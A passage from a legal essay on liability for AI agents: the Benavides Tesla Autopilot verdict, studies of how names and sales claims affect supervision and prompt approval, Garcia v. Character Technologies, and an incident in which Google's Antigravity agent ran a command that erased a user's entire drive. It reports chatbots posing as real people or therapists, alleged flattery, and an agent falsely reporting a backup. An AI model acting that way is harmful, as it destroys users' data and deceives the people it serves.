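Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share, about $86.4 million. Some other states would let the victims collect the whole compensatory award from either party and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves.

The driver's admitted fault therefore reduced the claim by two-thirds but did not defeat it. If the jury had found that McGee was the sole cause, Tesla would have owed nothing.

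The victims recovered damages because none of the fault was theirs. A careless user whose agent deletes the wrong files is in a worse position, because the person harmed is also partly at fault. If a jury divided the blame as this one did, the user would recover a third of the loss in a state like California and nothing in a state that bars plaintiffs who are mostly to blame. Florida has barred them since 2023, so if McGee had the same accident today and sued over his own injuries, he would lose under the same division of blame.

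The jury's division of fault therefore matters a great deal to an agent's user, and because jurors have no formula for it, advertising may have more effect here than anywhere else in the case. If a seller's claim that nobody needs to watch the agent lowers the user's share from 55% to 45%, a user in a state with a 50% bar recovers 55% of the loss instead of nothing.

### Marketing and punishment

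Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the Florida Supreme Court has compared the recklessness required to that needed for a manslaughter conviction. Marquette's commentator expected the punitive claim to allow Musk's boasts into evidence to show Tesla's attitude to safety.

By Tesla's account, Judge Bloom decided at the close of the evidence that the marketing could not support punitive damages, because McGee had not heard Musk's statements and they had not caused the crash. The punitive claim had to rest on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents. The jury could still use Musk's statements in deciding whether the car was defective.

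If other courts follow this distinction, advertising will count towards punitive damages only when it reached the person whose conduct led to the harm. A user who read that an agent "runs unattended" and left it running overnight could show that link, which Benavides's family could not. But the user would also need a tort claim, since courts generally don't award punitive damages for breach of contract, and very few cases of lost files would involve conduct close to manslaughter.

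No one knows whether the jurors kept the two uses of the evidence separate. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked them in closing arguments to use the award to make the company choose its words more carefully.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, but she refused in a ruling dated February 20, 2026. Insurance Journal reported that she found the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek reported the case number as No. 26-10858. No decision has been reported yet.

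Two groups of Tesla's supporters filed briefs on July 9, 2026. Three trade associations joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which covers the whole verdict. One of them, NetChoice, represents online businesses, so the brief represents the interests of companies close to the sellers of software agents.

The Chamber worries mainly about incentives. The plaintiffs argued that this car needed camera-based driver monitoring and limits on where its features work because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. So Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even though such features prevent many accidents. In its brief, the Chamber also warns that a jury may judge an old product by what has since become normal, noting that seat belts went from a new invention to a legal requirement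 within about ten years.

Hindsight is a real problem, and Florida law requires jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The argument about incentives is weaker than the Chamber thinks, because one feature can make a safeguard necessary. An assistant with permission to delete files needs a recycle bin more than one that only suggests commands. Still, if courts applied this principle carelessly, companies might drop a useful feature rather than add every conceivable safeguard to it.

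The Chamber argues that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers that it is dangerous to run a stop sign while looking for a phone. That is obviously true of an ordinary car, but the disputed danger was that a person whose car steers well for weeks will gradually stop watching the road.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, addresses only punitive damages. It argues that courts should not punish a company that followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than somebody else. It cites decisions in which courts refused to hold manufacturers responsible for reckless drivers, including a 1967 federal ruling for General Motors over advertisements promoting a car's speed. An advertisement for speed may tempt a driver to take a risk, but it doesn't suggest that the car will handle the danger.

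Both briefs rely heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Federal judges applying Florida law normally have to follow such decisions. Judge Bloom had distinguished the case before trial, partly because it concerned whether the plaintiff could add a punitive claim and partly because the evidence in *Banner* of what Tesla knew seemed thinner. Tesla replies that the *Banner* plaintiff had already finished gathering evidence by that stage. The Florida court also wrote that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out "technology that it did not advertise and that did not exist", which implies that a company might be liable for leaving out technology it had advertised.

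Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, and the parties disagree about which award that is. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which makes the cap $387 million. Tesla says it should be the company's own share. The Florida Supreme Court used the reduced figure when it judged a punitive award in a 2023 tobacco case, though it did not expressly decide how to read the cap. Tesla and its supporters also argue that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here. The results would be very different:

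| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None allowed | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla also wants the compensatory award cut to $69 million, which would leave it owing about $23 million. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability, because the facts of *Banner* are similar and appeals courts are reluctant to reweigh evidence that a jury has heard.

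Tesla also complains that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury by accusing the company of hiding the crash records, because hiding them could not have caused the accident. Judge Bloom did not let the plaintiffs use the accusation to seek punitive damages but did let them argue that it showed Tesla knew about the defects. She later sanctioned the company over its conduct in the case. Sellers of agents could face a similar dispute, because they may hold the only complete record of what the software did before the files disappeared.

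### The name

Benavides's lawyers didn't need to prove that the name "Autopilot" had misled McGee. Judge Bloom's pretrial order quotes an investigation in which the federal road-safety regulator concluded that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". The regulator also noted that other carmakers tended to use words like "assist". In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, and 7% of the owners of a popular car is a lot of people. Cummings admitted having no study showing that the name confused drivers, though researchers have run experiments on the question.

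The name was also at issue in *Mendoza v. Tesla*. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza-Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire truck on a California highway. Unlike Benavides's family, his family was suing for someone who they said had believed Tesla's and Musk's claims about the car. A May 2025 court ruling addressed the name, but the parties settled in September 2026, so no jury decided how far the name had misled him.

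California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, could act without waiting for a crash. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in the state. As with the order against DoNotPay, the remedy was a change of wording. It did not require Tesla to change how the system checks on drivers.

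Buyers who say they paid for abilities the cars lacked have also sued Tesla. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, the company argues that they can't sue as a group without proof that all of them saw the statement on its website. Exposure to the advertising matters a great deal in deception cases like this one, but Tesla lost in Florida even though the driver had not seen most of its advertising.

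### From a road to a folder

None of the victims in *Benavides* had agreed to Tesla's terms, and the claims were for a death and severe injuries. So neither a liability cap nor the economic loss rule blocked them, though either could end a claim over deleted files before a jury heard about foreseeable misuse. The closest equivalent with a software agent is harm to third parties, such as a florist's customers whose addresses are exposed by the florist's agent. These customers haven't accepted the software company's terms or approved any command, but their losses are mostly financial or a matter of privacy, and they may find it simpler to sue the florist.

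McGee also had a driving licence. He had passed a test, and he admitted knowing that the law required him to watch the road. Tesla's claim that the danger was obvious depended on drivers knowing this. Running an agent requires no licence, so a beginner who approves a delete command without understanding it has a better excuse than McGee did. A jury that followed the same reasoning should assign the beginner a smaller share of the blame.

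Tesla's best technical defence was that no car in 2019 would have stopped for that Tahoe. An agent company would find it hard to make a similar argument about deleted files, because computers have had recycle bins for decades.

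## Experiments on whether names and claims change how people supervise

The argument from *Stevens* that promotion can undo a warning depends on sales claims changing what people do, as does much of the case for giving careless users a smaller share of the blame. Researchers have tested for that effect most directly with cars, and only partly with software agents.

### One car, two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment, paid for by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in which 90 drivers learned about the same driving system under one of two names. Half learned about "DriveAssist" and half about "AutonoDrive". The drivers came from the Washington, DC area and had never used a car that steers itself and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. The car was a Cadillac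 with Super Cruise, and the researchers covered every logo.

Both groups received the same safety information, and none of it was false, but the emphasis differed. The DriveAssist booklet stressed the system's limits and showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head. Some drivers watched a video instead, and the AutonoDrive narrator read out the limits quickly and flatly. Others rode with a demonstrator, who for AutonoDrive raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system. Software companies can present their products in much the same way, by advertising ease and listing the limits in their terms.

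The drivers filled in questionnaires before and after driving about 31 miles on a freeway with a researcher beside them. All but two of the 90 understood from the start that they had to keep watching the road. Even so, the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system in all eight potential collisions they were asked about, most of which the car would probably not have avoided by itself. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it.

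| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system ignores cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

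Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, so taking one's hands off the wheel showed trust rather than misuse. Retaking the wheel was the real test of supervision. Near the end of the outward leg, the system handed control back without notice, and the researchers counted anyone who took more than four seconds to respond as too slow. The two groups did not differ reliably on that measure. The researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which makes the result harder to interpret. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures and tone changed with it.

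Driving the car did not correct the drivers' mistakes, and it made at least one more common. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought that the system would slow down for a tight curve, and afterwards 62% did. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant, uneventful drive raised people's opinion of everything the car could do. Someone whose agent has tidied twenty folders without trouble may likewise overestimate how well it will handle the next one.

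Singer and Jenness also describe earlier studies that followed drivers for longer. In a 2013 simulator study, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or false descriptions of a cruise-control system. Over three drives their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the exaggerated description trusted the system least by the end. In a later study on real roads, drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. That is a bad sign for agents, because permanent deletion of the wrong file is rare and most users will never have experienced it. A German simulator experiment came closest to measuring harm. People who had been introduced to a more automated car in a way that built up their trust looked away more, and in an emergency they reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash.

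*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the journal version of the 2020 experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new drivers, and its results concern a car with 2018 software.

### The name alone

A survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, tested the names of driving systems on their own. Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) reports on telephone interviews in 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers, who heard the systems' names but not their manufacturers. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot,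 twice as many as for the other systems.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* singled out Autopilot as the name that suggests drivers can look elsewhere. But the drivers were most wary of Super Cruise, the only one of those three systems designed for hands-free use, so names can mislead in both directions. Leaving out the word "Tesla" probably didn't hide who makes Autopilot, so some people would have been answering from years of news about the company. All of them were also giving opinions about a car they weren't driving.

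### How people answer an agent's prompts

For software agents, most of the evidence is about permission prompts, and most of the people studied were programmers.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are harmless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

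Anthropic had a reason to publish a low refusal rate for people, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Still, with a refusal rate of one in twenty, real users would have to be many times more careful before a prompt late in a long session protected most of them.

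The check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A novice is probably safer with it. It also changes the legal position. A company that relies on prompts can say that the user approved the deletion, but if the automated check lets a bad command through, the user has not approved it.

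By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed approval prompts or told the software not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still supervising, but had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is hard for a novice to do.

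Usage logs like these cover real work over months, which no experiment here does, but they don't show why users behave as they do. A user may turn off approval prompts because of a sales page, growing trust in the agent, or boredom. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may be people adjusting the product to their preferences.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a little evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. The testers' 13.6%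 suggests that people overrate how well they check requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 105 of them, the user's review was part of the problem. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some involving both. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because people don't report tasks that went well.

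### Novices and prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry, the people that effortlessness claims are aimed at. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second had a model screen the actions first, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never").

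The novices who had to review every action did fairly well, blocking about 60% of the unrequested actions and allowing 94% of the requested ones. But 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested, although the prompt described it in plain language. A plain prompt like the one suggested earlier for the lost lease would therefore help, but perhaps a third of users might still lose the file. That share could be lower in real use, because the deletion was imaginary and this may have made people careless, or higher, because 18 prompts is too few for fatigue to set in.

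The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan added people to the third group after random assignment ended. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a user who sincerely testifies to having monitored the agent may be wrong.

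In a smaller study, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks and rated how much they wanted to approve its actions. The average rating was 4.65 for the email task, compared with 2.50 to 2.85 for low-stakes tasks such as getting advice, but the agent did not ask for the confirmation they wanted. Twenty students don't represent the public, but a larger survey of this kind would be good evidence under the consumer-expectations test.

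Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also provides some evidence about whether the no-skill claims are true. People in non-software jobs reached a verified success in 26% of their sessions and software workers in 30%, so "no coding experience required" holds up quite well. Knowing the subject of the task mattered more. People who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with intermediate knowledge or better. A model judged both expertise and success from transcripts, and a session can succeed and still destroy a file along the way.

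### Changing only the description

Two recent experiments varied how researchers described an AI product to people and kept the product the same.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed US adults without AI expertise either no video or a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental abilities. In a follow-up, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that was often wrong. They gave the chatbot's answer about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. But when the chatbot contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video went along with 57% of its answers, against an average of 62%. A sober description may help people act on visible warning signs.

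*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 students used the same ordinary computer mouse three times. Twice the researchers told them, falsely, that AI was helping. The students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but their speed and accuracy didn't change. No student suspected the deception, and many said the pointer felt smoother. The task was clicking on targets, which gives people nothing to supervise, so the study is better evidence of how claims affect what people believe than of how they affect the care people take.

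All of these experiments changed what people believed. The effects on behavior were smaller and less consistent, and nobody seems to have varied how an agent is described to novices and then watched them supervise it.

### What a court could infer about one user

In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the claim more likely than not contributed to the loss. Group averages can sometimes show this for an individual. In the car experiment, 56% of AutonoDrive drivers were wrong about cars alongside, against 16% of DriveAssist drivers. If the upbeat AutonoDrive description prevented no mistakes, then it caused about 40 of every 56 mistakes among AutonoDrive drivers (71%). A court could reasonably conclude that the description probably caused any one of those drivers' mistakes.

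The same calculation gives a different answer for behavior. AutonoDrive drivers had their hands off the wheel 88% of the time and the others 77%, so most of the hands-off driving would have happened anyway. A user who lost files would therefore need evidence that the claim changed their own behavior, such as a record of turning off the prompts an hour after reading that the agent "runs unattended".

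The seller would answer that people click through prompts out of habit, whatever the sales page promised, and the behaviour of Anthropic's testers supports that. But a company that proves its users approve nearly everything also proves that its prompts are a poor safeguard, which helps a claim that the design was defective. Whether careless approval was foreseeable depends on what users generally do, not on one user's reasons, and since August 2026 sellers have been able to read that most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

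### The missing experiment

A direct test would need about 750 people who have never programmed. Researchers would show half of them a sales page promising that the agent needs no experience or supervision, and the other half a page for the same agent that advises checking every deletion. The software, the prompts and the terms would be identical. Each participant would work with files for a few weeks and lose part of their payment if an important one disappeared. The researchers would plant an unrequested deletion in the first session and another near the end, and record who approved each one, how long they took, whether they opened the list of files and whether they had kept a backup.

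The number comes from Yan's result. If 35% approve the deletion after the cautious page and 45% after the effortless one, a study needs roughly 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The effortless page would then account for about 10 of every 45 approvals. That is too few to show that it probably swayed a particular user, though a jury might still consider it when dividing blame. The page would be the more likely explanation for any one approval only if the approval rate after it exceeded 70%.

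Sellers could test the effect of their claims more cheaply. Companies commonly show different versions of a sales page to randomly chosen visitors to see which one sells better. A company that kept those records and its permission logs could check whether customers who saw the page with bolder claims later approved more deletions. A plaintiff's lawyer could request both sets of records.

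## Whether software is a product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

The parties in *Benavides* did not have to argue about whether a Tesla is a product. A company that sells an agent would probably first raise the question of whether its agent is a product, because strict liability and both design tests apply only to products. If the agent is a service, a user can generally sue only for negligence, and the First Amendment may defeat even that claim if the agent's output is speech.

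### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went picking with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as their guide, ate what they had gathered and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, claiming that the book gave misleading information about the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

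In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the publisher, Putnam. The court reasoned that a book's ideas are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that authors would stop sharing ideas if they faced strict liability. The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to how-to books about dangerous activities, but the court didn't think anyone could draw that line. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

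Putnam had told readers on the flyleaf that they would be able to identify particular mushrooms "at a glance", which is an effortlessness claim. The judges did not discuss this claim, but they did say that a publisher can take on a duty by vouching for something, and cited a case against the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its guaranty seal on a defective product.

Other courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit accepted those decisions. It said a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one. It also suggested in passing that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product, which helps agent users, though the case did not involve software. A footnote is less helpful to them, because the court thought that section 402B, the strict rule on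 false advertising that the Hauters relied on in their suit over the Golfing Gizmo, does not apply to ideas either.

### Section 19

The Restatement Third defines a product in section 19 as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, count as products if people distribute and use them in a way similar enough to tangible personal property.

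Lawyers read this definition in opposite ways. The law firm Reed Smith thinks many courts have dismissed claims against software companies because the definition uses the word "tangible", because software is often licensed rather than sold, and because its failures look like bad service. Sanchez (2026), a law student with a computer science degree, reads the same section as extending the definition to intangibles and excluding services. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In one decision that the American Law Institute summarizes, a federal appeals court applied section 19 to a New Jersey claim and held that the software was not a product. Reutiman argues in *Defective Information* that courts should drop the tangibility test because judges using it have "twisted the definition of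 product beyond recognition". The European Union has avoided the problem by listing software as a product, as the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* notes. Bills in the US Congress would define AI systems as products.

Sales law may not cover software for a similar reason. Bexis (2023), a defence-side blogger, writes that most courts do not count general intangibles as "goods" under the commercial code.

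### The chatbot case

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with bots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to talking with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed an earlier version of the technology.

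In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

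Florida uses the older Restatement Second, which gives only physical examples of products, so Conway looked at how other judges had treated apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the plaintiff was hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas it conveyed. In 2024, another Florida judge recommended the same approach in a suit over missing age checks on the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended the case before the court adopted the recommendation.

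Conway made the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to some of what the chatbots had said, including sexual remarks and comments about suicide. She also objected that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and programmed its chatbots to seem human.

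Design is harder to separate from content than that wording suggests. The human mannerisms included stuttering and sounds like "Uhm", which are part of what the chatbots say. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. By that logic, a lawyer could turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about a missing filter, and an appeals court might well think this goes too far.

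Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. In Conway's view, it never explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI model. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory.

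Garcia lost only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment survived. So did her claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

In the deceptive practices claim, Garcia alleged that many chatbots insisted they were real people and that some claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway accepted these as examples of deceptive conduct by the company. A user whose agent falsely reported making a backup could try the same argument, even if the sales page was accurate.

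### A settlement, not a precedent

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and Dawn reported that the terms were undisclosed. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order.

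Several commentators have read too much into the order. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) that a federal judge had said chatbot outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement made it liable. Conway had left the speech question open and had found only that Garcia alleged enough against Google for the claims to proceed. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is on Garcia's side, wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the judge had reached the core issue of whether the language model was a defective product. But Conway's product ruling concerned the app, and she did not decide whether anything was defective. Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), treats the case as "confirming" that courts now apply design-based analysis to standalone AI systems. But one trial judge's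 preliminary order binds no other court, so it is weak evidence of what courts generally do.

The product ruling is firmer than the speech ruling because Conway did not limit it to that stage of the case, but it still rests on unproven allegations. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

Judges disagree even about older kinds of software, such as social media platforms. A federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed over particular features of the platforms. A California state judge held that the platforms are not products but allowed a negligence claim.

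The next decisions will probably come from suits against OpenAI. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases over ChatGPT in February 2026. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers call ChatGPT a "software based service" in these cases. In the National Law Review's view, that description would be decisive if the court accepted it. As of December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

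OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida, where it has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's position that ChatGPT can't be a product. In April 2026 another federal judge ruled against OpenAI in a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes that ruling, which concerned a parallel lawsuit in state court and not whether ChatGPT is a product. No reported ruling from 2026 seems to have settled that question for any AI system.

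### Interface, defaults and slogans in one complaint

Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by describing everything the company controls as a single product. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the plaintiffs in *Garcia* and two other chatbot cases all call the chatbot a consumer product rather than a service. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* discusses Character.AI's human-like design alongside its slogan, "AI that feels alive". The Tech Justice Law Project's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2026, combines ChatGPT's alleged flattery, the decision to squeeze months of safety testing into a week, and reassuring statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

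This approach shifts attention from individual messages, which look like speech, to choices people at the company made. The marketing also helps show that the company distributes its software as a product. The judge in the Grindr case listed the app's marketing among the reasons for treating the app as a product. In a case about an agent, a lawyer could combine the "no experience needed" slogan, the approval prompt and a default setting that permits permanent deletion.

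A court might accept the default setting as part of a product but treat the slogan, which doesn't itself delete anything, only as evidence of what users expected. That evidence would still help the plaintiff, since the jury in *Benavides* heard Tesla's advertising for the same purpose.

### An agent that deletes files

The company that sold the agent in the lost-lease example would have a weaker speech defence than Character Technologies, because deleting a file is an action that communicates no idea. Although the model produced the delete command as text, that text caused the harm by making a computer erase files, not by persuading a reader. In *Winter* the judges explained that a compass maker can be liable if the compass malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff. An agent that erases the wrong file seems closer to that compass than to the mushroom guide.

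The defence is stronger if the agent only gives advice. If it falsely tells the user that two files are duplicates and the user then deletes one by hand, the user has relied on false information, much like the mushroom pickers. If the agent makes the same false statement in a prompt and deletes the file after the user clicks "approve", the case falls in between. The user's lawyer would do better to focus on the missing recycle bin than on the false statement.

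The argument that the agent is a service is harder to answer. The user pays by the month, the model usually runs on the company's computers, and the company can change it overnight. But Sewell Setzer also paid for a subscription, and Conway did not treat that as a reason to call the app a service. She noted that Florida applies strict liability to companies that lease out products, so a user does not have to own the product that caused the harm.

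Marketing can help either side. Replit's comparison of its product to a team of engineers makes it sound like a service, since customers hire engineers. Base44's "No setup" suggests a standard item that works the same for everyone, which brings it closer to the goods in section 19. But a company that relied on the comparison with engineers could look careless if its product erased a client's only copy of a file, as an engineer would.

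If a court classified the agent as a service, the user could still sue for negligence, and the advertising would still be relevant. Conway found that Character Technologies had a duty of care partly because it had released an app whose risks it allegedly knew about and could control. A company that invites beginners to run destructive commands similarly creates a foreseeable risk. But the user would have to prove what a careful company would have done, because the burden of proof would not shift to the company as it does under *Barker*.

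## Three coding agents that deleted users' data

Whether an agent is a product matters to users only when they have a loss to recover. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted data belonging to an investor, a photographer and a small software company. All three users posted accounts of the incidents online.

### The photographer's drive

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a program in which AI agents write, run and test software, as a preview that was free for individuals. Google (2025) told developers that an agent could write a feature, launch the application and test it in a browser, "all without synchronous human intervention", and that they could check its logic "at a glance". Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* quotes Google describing Antigravity as "built for user trust", whether the user was a professional or "a hobbyist vibe-coding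 in their spare time". (Vibe coding means describing the software one wants and leaving the code to the AI.) In the launch text, which TechSpot reproduces, Google looked forward to "anyone with an idea" being able to build it.

One person who took up the offer was a photographer and graphic designer in Greece. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) calls him Tassos M and reports that he was not a developer and knew only a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages used to build web pages. He wanted a tool for rating his pictures and sorting them into folders by rating. He ran Antigravity in Turbo mode, in which the agent carries out commands without asking.

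On November 27 the app needed a restart, and he asked the agent to clear the app's cache of temporary files first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The command should have ended with the path to the project's cache folder, but it ended with the top of the D drive, so it erased the whole drive.

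The files skipped the Recycle Bin, and his attempts to recover them largely failed, though he had copies of most of them on another drive. He accepted some of the blame, but wrote on Reddit that the creator shared it for building a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company was investigating "what this developer encountered", although he had said he wasn't a developer.

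By May 2026, Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* described three settings for commands. With "Off", the agent asks before running any command that isn't on the user's allow list. With "Auto", the agent decides when to ask. With "Turbo", it runs every command except those on the user's deny list. A separate setting, off by default, lets the agent view and edit files outside the project's folder. If that default already applied in November, it didn't stop the command, perhaps because it governed only the agent's file tools, not the commands it ran.

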